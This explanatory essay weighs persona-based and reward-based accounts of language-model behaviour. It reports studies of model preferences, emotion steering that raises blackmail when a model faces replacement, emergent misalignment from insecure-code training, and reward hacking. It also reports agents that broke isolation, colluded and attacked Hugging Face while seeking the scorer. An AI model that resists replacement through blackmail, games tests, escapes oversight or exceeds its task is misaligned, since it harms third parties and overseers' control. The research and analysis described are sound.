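One experiment is evidence against both extremes, or at least against the simplest version of the second. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was given a user's message to continue, not answer. In it, the user promised a probability puzzle if a coin landed heads and a request for help with mass poisoning if it landed tails, and the text stopped just before the result. The model wrote "heads" 88 per cent of the time and "tails" 1 per cent. Over 50 such messages, the base model usually gave the two results about equal chances. So the Assistant's preferences affected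 the user's side of the conversation, which shouldn't happen if the network only predicts what users write. But the preferences were still recognizably the Assistant's, not a monster's, and may simply affect everything the network writes.

Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of a model's behaviour the Assistant explains. They note that programs such as AlphaZero learn goals entirely from reward, with no human characters to draw on, and that language models could develop goals similarly with much heavier post-training. But they had not found their theory to be a worse guide during 2025, when post-training grew a great deal.

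### Five hundred outcomes

A model that plays different characters from one moment to the next might have inconsistent preferences. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested this by asking 23 models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. The models had to answer A or B, and the researchers asked each question in both orders and combined the answers.

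They then looked for a set of scores, or utilities, that would reproduce the choices. Each outcome *x* has an average utility μ and a variance σ², which allows for inconsistent answers, and the probability of choosing *x* over *y* is

P(*x* over *y*) = Φ[(μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)]

where Φ gives the share of a bell curve that lies below a given point. If *x* scores 1, *y* scores 0 and each has a variance of 0.5, the model should choose *x* 84 per cent of the time.

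Such scores fitted the choices of larger models better. The largest models had circular preferences, choosing A over B, B over C and C over A, in fewer than 1 per cent of the sampled sets of three options. Tossing a coin for each pair would produce such circles 25 per cent of the time. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named their highest-scoring option more than 60 per cent of the time.

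Some of the preferences were unpleasant. GPT-4o's choices implied that it valued one Japanese life about as much as ten American ones, and its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. Larger models also gave lower scores to futures in which their preferences had changed, though the researchers add that this doesn't show the models resisting such changes. More reassuringly, larger models generally showed a strong preference against gaining power by force.

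The ten-to-one figure could come from a strong national bias, or from a slight one in a model whose choices depend little on the number of lives. The researchers assumed that utility rises with the logarithm of that number. Suppose ten times as many lives add only 0.23 to utility. A national bias of 0.23 is then enough to produce an exchange rate of ten to one, although with equal numbers (and the variances used above) the model would choose the favoured country only 59 per cent of the time.

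Another objection is that the preferences shift with the wording. Mazeika and colleagues accept that framing affects choices, so they also reversed the order of the options. This keeps a bias toward one position from skewing the average, but it hides how the model is choosing. A model that always answers A will seem indifferent between the two outcomes, although it may not have compared them. Mazeika and colleagues also note that a model may deny valuing one country's people above another's when asked directly. They conclude that the forced choices reveal values that the model's direct answers conceal, but one could equally conclude that its answers depend on how the question is asked.

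People are inconsistent too, and may support a policy under one name and oppose it under another. But models may be inconsistent in different ways and for different reasons, so Robert Long's warning about mistakes also applies to preferences.

The models' preferences also became more alike as the models grew larger, which Mazeika's group suspects is because they were pretrained on overlapping text. If so, the preferences may belong to a character that many developers' models learned from much the same books and websites. But we can learn very little from stable written choices about whether a character, a trained aim or something else produces them.

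### Desperation

Desperate people take risks they would refuse when calm. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues looked for something similar in Claude Sonnet 4.5 (*Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, 2026). They had it write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotions, from "happy" to "desperate", and recorded its internal activity. They then subtracted the average activity for all the emotions from the average for each one, which left a pattern characteristic of that emotion.

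The patterns also appeared in text that didn't name the emotion. For example, when a user described taking a painkiller, their activity changed as the dose went from safe to dangerous, with the rest of the sentence unchanged.

To find out whether the patterns affect behaviour, the researchers added them to the network's activity, a technique called steering. They began with 64 activities, which were compared in pairs and rated like chess players. Adding the "blissful" pattern while the model read about an activity raised that activity's rating by 212 points on average, and adding the "hostile" pattern lowered it by 303. On the usual chess scale, a player rated 212 points above an opponent wins about 77 per cent of the time.

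The researchers then placed the model in a fictional company, where it read emails showing that another system was about to replace it and that the executive in charge was having an affair. Without steering, it blackmailed him in 22 per cent of trials. With modest steering towards "desperate" it did so in 72 per cent, and with equally strong steering towards "calm" it never did. The experiment covered only one scenario. It used an early version of the model because the finished version so often suspected a test that it did not blackmail anyone.

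Anger had a less obvious effect. A small increase made blackmail more common, but a large one led the model to tell the whole company about the affair, so it could no longer threaten to reveal it. A furious person might easily do the same. This is better evidence of a humanlike pattern than the effect of desperation, because a change that simply made the model nastier wouldn't be expected to spoil its plan.

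These results are evidence about why a model might resist being replaced. Desperation would be part of imitating a frightened person, while it has no obvious use for an agent that protects itself only as a means to its goal. But steering may also have led the model to treat the situation as more urgent, which would affect a calculating agent too.

Sofroniew and colleagues call these patterns functional emotions and stress that they don't imply any feeling. They found no lasting emotional state in the network's activity. The patterns follow whichever emotion matters at that point in the text, and the network uses the same ones for the user, the Assistant and people in stories. A novelist who writes a frightened child and then an angry father also keeps track of both feelings without being frightened or angry. But when a network's output can send real emails, the character it is writing matters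 to the people who receive them.

### Bad code and old birds

In 2025, Betley, Tan and colleagues found that training a model on a narrow task could change its character much more broadly than intended. In *Emergent misalignment*, they trained models on examples in which an assistant answers ordinary programming requests with insecure code. A later paper, *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), gives the number of examples as 6,000.

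The original GPT-4o rarely wrote such code. According to Nature Asia, the retrained version did so more than 80 per cent of the time. It also gave harmful or hostile answers to about 20 per cent of a set of questions unrelated to programming, while the original gave none. When asked for its philosophical thoughts, it might reply that AI should enslave humanity. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) reports that the rate of harmful or hostile answers rose to about 50 per cent with the newer GPT-4.1.

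Models trained on secure code did not start giving hostile answers, and neither did models trained on insecure code that the user had asked for as teaching material. The insecure code was much the same whether or not the user had asked for it, so the hostility apparently depended on what the code implied about whoever wrote it.

The persona view predicts this. If training works like evidence about the Assistant, we can calculate its effect using probability. Suppose the odds are 99 to 1 that the Assistant is conscientious rather than malicious. Suppose also that a malicious programmer plants a flaw half the time, while a conscientious one leaves a flaw in 1 per cent of cases. After one flawed program, the probability of malice is about 34 per cent. After two, it is 96 per cent. A malicious character will also give bad advice about medicine and marriage. If the user asked for the flaws, they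 are not evidence of malice, and the odds don't change. Marks and colleagues think this picture of training is somewhat too simple, but it captures the idea.

In another example, which doesn't involve malice, researchers trained a model to use archaic names for birds, and it began to state that the United States has 38 states, which was true in the late nineteenth century. This makes sense if the model has taken on a character from that period, but a general tendency to behave badly couldn't explain it.

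Researchers have since looked for the character inside the network. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* describes a pattern of activity that existed before the harmful training. Removing it throughout that training cut the rate of harmful answers from 27.7 per cent to zero, and adding it to a model without the training raised the rate to as much as 45.4 per cent. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) got rates of up to 62 per cent by adding single features, and could largely undo the damage by shifting features the opposite way.

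Vetter and colleagues also found that training a model on relevant documents written by people didn't reliably make it hostile, but training it on questions and answers generated from the same documents did. This fits the theory about human characters quite well, because villainous answers from the Assistant show the model what the Assistant is like, whereas a villain's speech in a novel shows it only that villains exist.

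Other findings are harder to explain this way. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) trained one model on six kinds of harmful data, including risky financial advice. Some of the resulting models behaved badly and described themselves accordingly, while others behaved badly but identified themselves as well-behaved AI systems. We could explain the second group as hypocrites, who are common in human writing, but a theory predicts little if any result can be explained by choosing another character.

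*Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* reports that the training method affects how far the bad behaviour spreads, even when the data is the same. The persona view gives no reason to expect this, since the same examples provide the same evidence about the Assistant. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes that the training both selects a worse character and damages the model's ability to portray characters.

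A rival explanation, which does not involve characters, is that general harmfulness is easier for a network to learn than harmfulness only in code. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) describes earlier work that argues for this on the grounds that the general solution fits the examples better and is more stable. Both this and the persona view could be true, since human writing may be why the network has a general form of harmfulness to learn. As of November 2026, *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) still calls the question open, because each explanation is based on different data and models, and nobody can yet test them against one another.

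### Playing to the scorer

Some models focus on how a program will score their work. When a model exploits the scoring instead of doing the task, developers call it reward hacking. A character's motives should come from the text the model was trained on, but few novels mention this kind of scoring.

Sofroniew and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to add up lists of numbers faster than its programming language allowed. The test lists happened to rise in equal steps, like 3, 5, 7, so a formula could give the total. In some trials the model wrote a program that checked only the first ten numbers and then applied the formula. The program passed the tests but would give a wrong total for any list that broke the pattern later on. The model did this in 30 per cent of trials without steering, in every trial when the researchers added desperation, and in none when they suppressed it. With added desperation,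 the model's written reasoning often showed no sign of emotion.

Reward and character can also combine to shape what a model does. MacDiarmid and colleagues, as summarized by Sofroniew's group, found that models which learnt to cheat in Anthropic's own training environments went on to cooperate with malicious users and sabotage research code. Training rewarded them for passing tests, not for sabotage. As with the insecure code, learning to cheat may lead a model to play the sort of character who cheats.

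The largest known case of such behaviour came in July 2026, when about 1,200 AI agents that OpenAI was testing on security tasks found a way to exchange messages, though OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that many of the agents already had a way to produce the answers. But the agents believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the answers, and they wanted to find out how to get past that check. OpenAI wasn't running any such check.

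METR, which evaluates AI systems independently, examined the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. It found that 97 showed interest in information about the scorer or access to it, 89 in solutions or records of other attempts, 66 in shared infrastructure or credentials, and 21 in helping their peers. Learning about the scorer was the main motive for about 60 per cent. An AI system did this sorting, and METR's investigators didn't have time to check it carefully. The sorting also relied on the agents' written reasoning, which may leave out what influenced them.

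Even with those doubts, this is this section's best evidence of aims set by training. The agents prioritized passing the test over doing what it was for. Many also recognized that the attack was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical, but this very rarely stopped them. Their interest in credentials needs no special explanation, since access is useful for almost any goal.

Still, the agents may have been playing the role of determined exam candidates, with no aim beyond the test. A student who discovers that an exam question has no answer might also want to see the mark scheme. METR's remit did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, though OpenAI has said that agents had been using unauthorized message boards in training since May.

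Some of the agents also made sacrifices that a pure score-seeker would avoid, running experiments likely to ruin their own chances so that others could learn from the results. One noted that it had a very large budget left and might forfeit its chance, then concluded, "Sacrifice rational." Cotra (2026), one of the investigators, writes in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that agents pressed one another into such sacrifices "in a very human way". Some of the volunteers thought the scorer would disqualify them anyway, so they may have believed they were giving up little. The agents may have learned loyalty to a team from human writing, where it is common, but training that happened to reward cooperation could also produce it.

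### What developers say their models are

Anthropic's *The persona selection model*, a short introduction to the theory, describes humanlike behaviour as the default result of training and adds, "We wouldn't know how to train an AI assistant that's not human-like".

However, Anthropic wants Claude to have a character unlike an ordinary human's. Fiction has few examples of an AI that is content to be switched off, works with copies of itself and is unsure what it is. Marks and colleagues describe Claude's constitution, the published document that sets out the company's values for the model, as partly an attempt to supply such a character, which post-training is then supposed to bring out. If this works, Claude's calm remarks about being switched off will show that it has learnt this character, but they will be weak evidence about anything beneath it.

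Long's *Language models are different from humans, and that's okay* stresses the differences instead. It points out that people can have experiences without words, while a model learnt language first and would have to build any experiences it has on top of that. Long and Anthropic disagree less than it seems, because Anthropic's claim is mainly about the Assistant and Long's is about the whole system. A humanlike character could be running on something very unlike a person.

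### Telling the explanations apart

The table sets each finding against the three hypotheses.

| Finding | Favours | Does not rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Consistent choices among 500 outcomes | None of them clearly | Any of the three |
| More and worse AI characters in the text, worse assistant | Human characters | Other processes beneath the character |
| Desperation raises blackmail and cheating | Human characters | Other processes beneath the character |
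| Insecure code leads to general hostility | Human characters | A general harmfulness that is simply easier to learn |
| Preference for "heads" in a user's message | Something beyond the character's own speech | The character's traits leaking into other text |
| Agents' interest in the scorer | Aims set by reward | A character determined to pass a test |
| Agents' sacrifices for one another | Human characters | Training that rewarded cooperation |

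The third hypothesis is the hardest to test because it allows humanlike behaviour nearly all the time. It makes a definite prediction only if someone specifies the purpose of the underlying process. With Alice and Bob, for example, researchers could check whether the network changes character whenever the Olympics come up.

The other two are easier to separate, at least in principle. Tice and colleagues changed the stories in the pretraining text, and the resulting assistant behaved differently. The matching experiment would keep the same stories, remove the training tasks that rewarded cheating, and test whether the scorer still influenced the resulting agents' behavior. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants investigators to be able to run such tests, which would require much deeper access to developers' models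 and training data.
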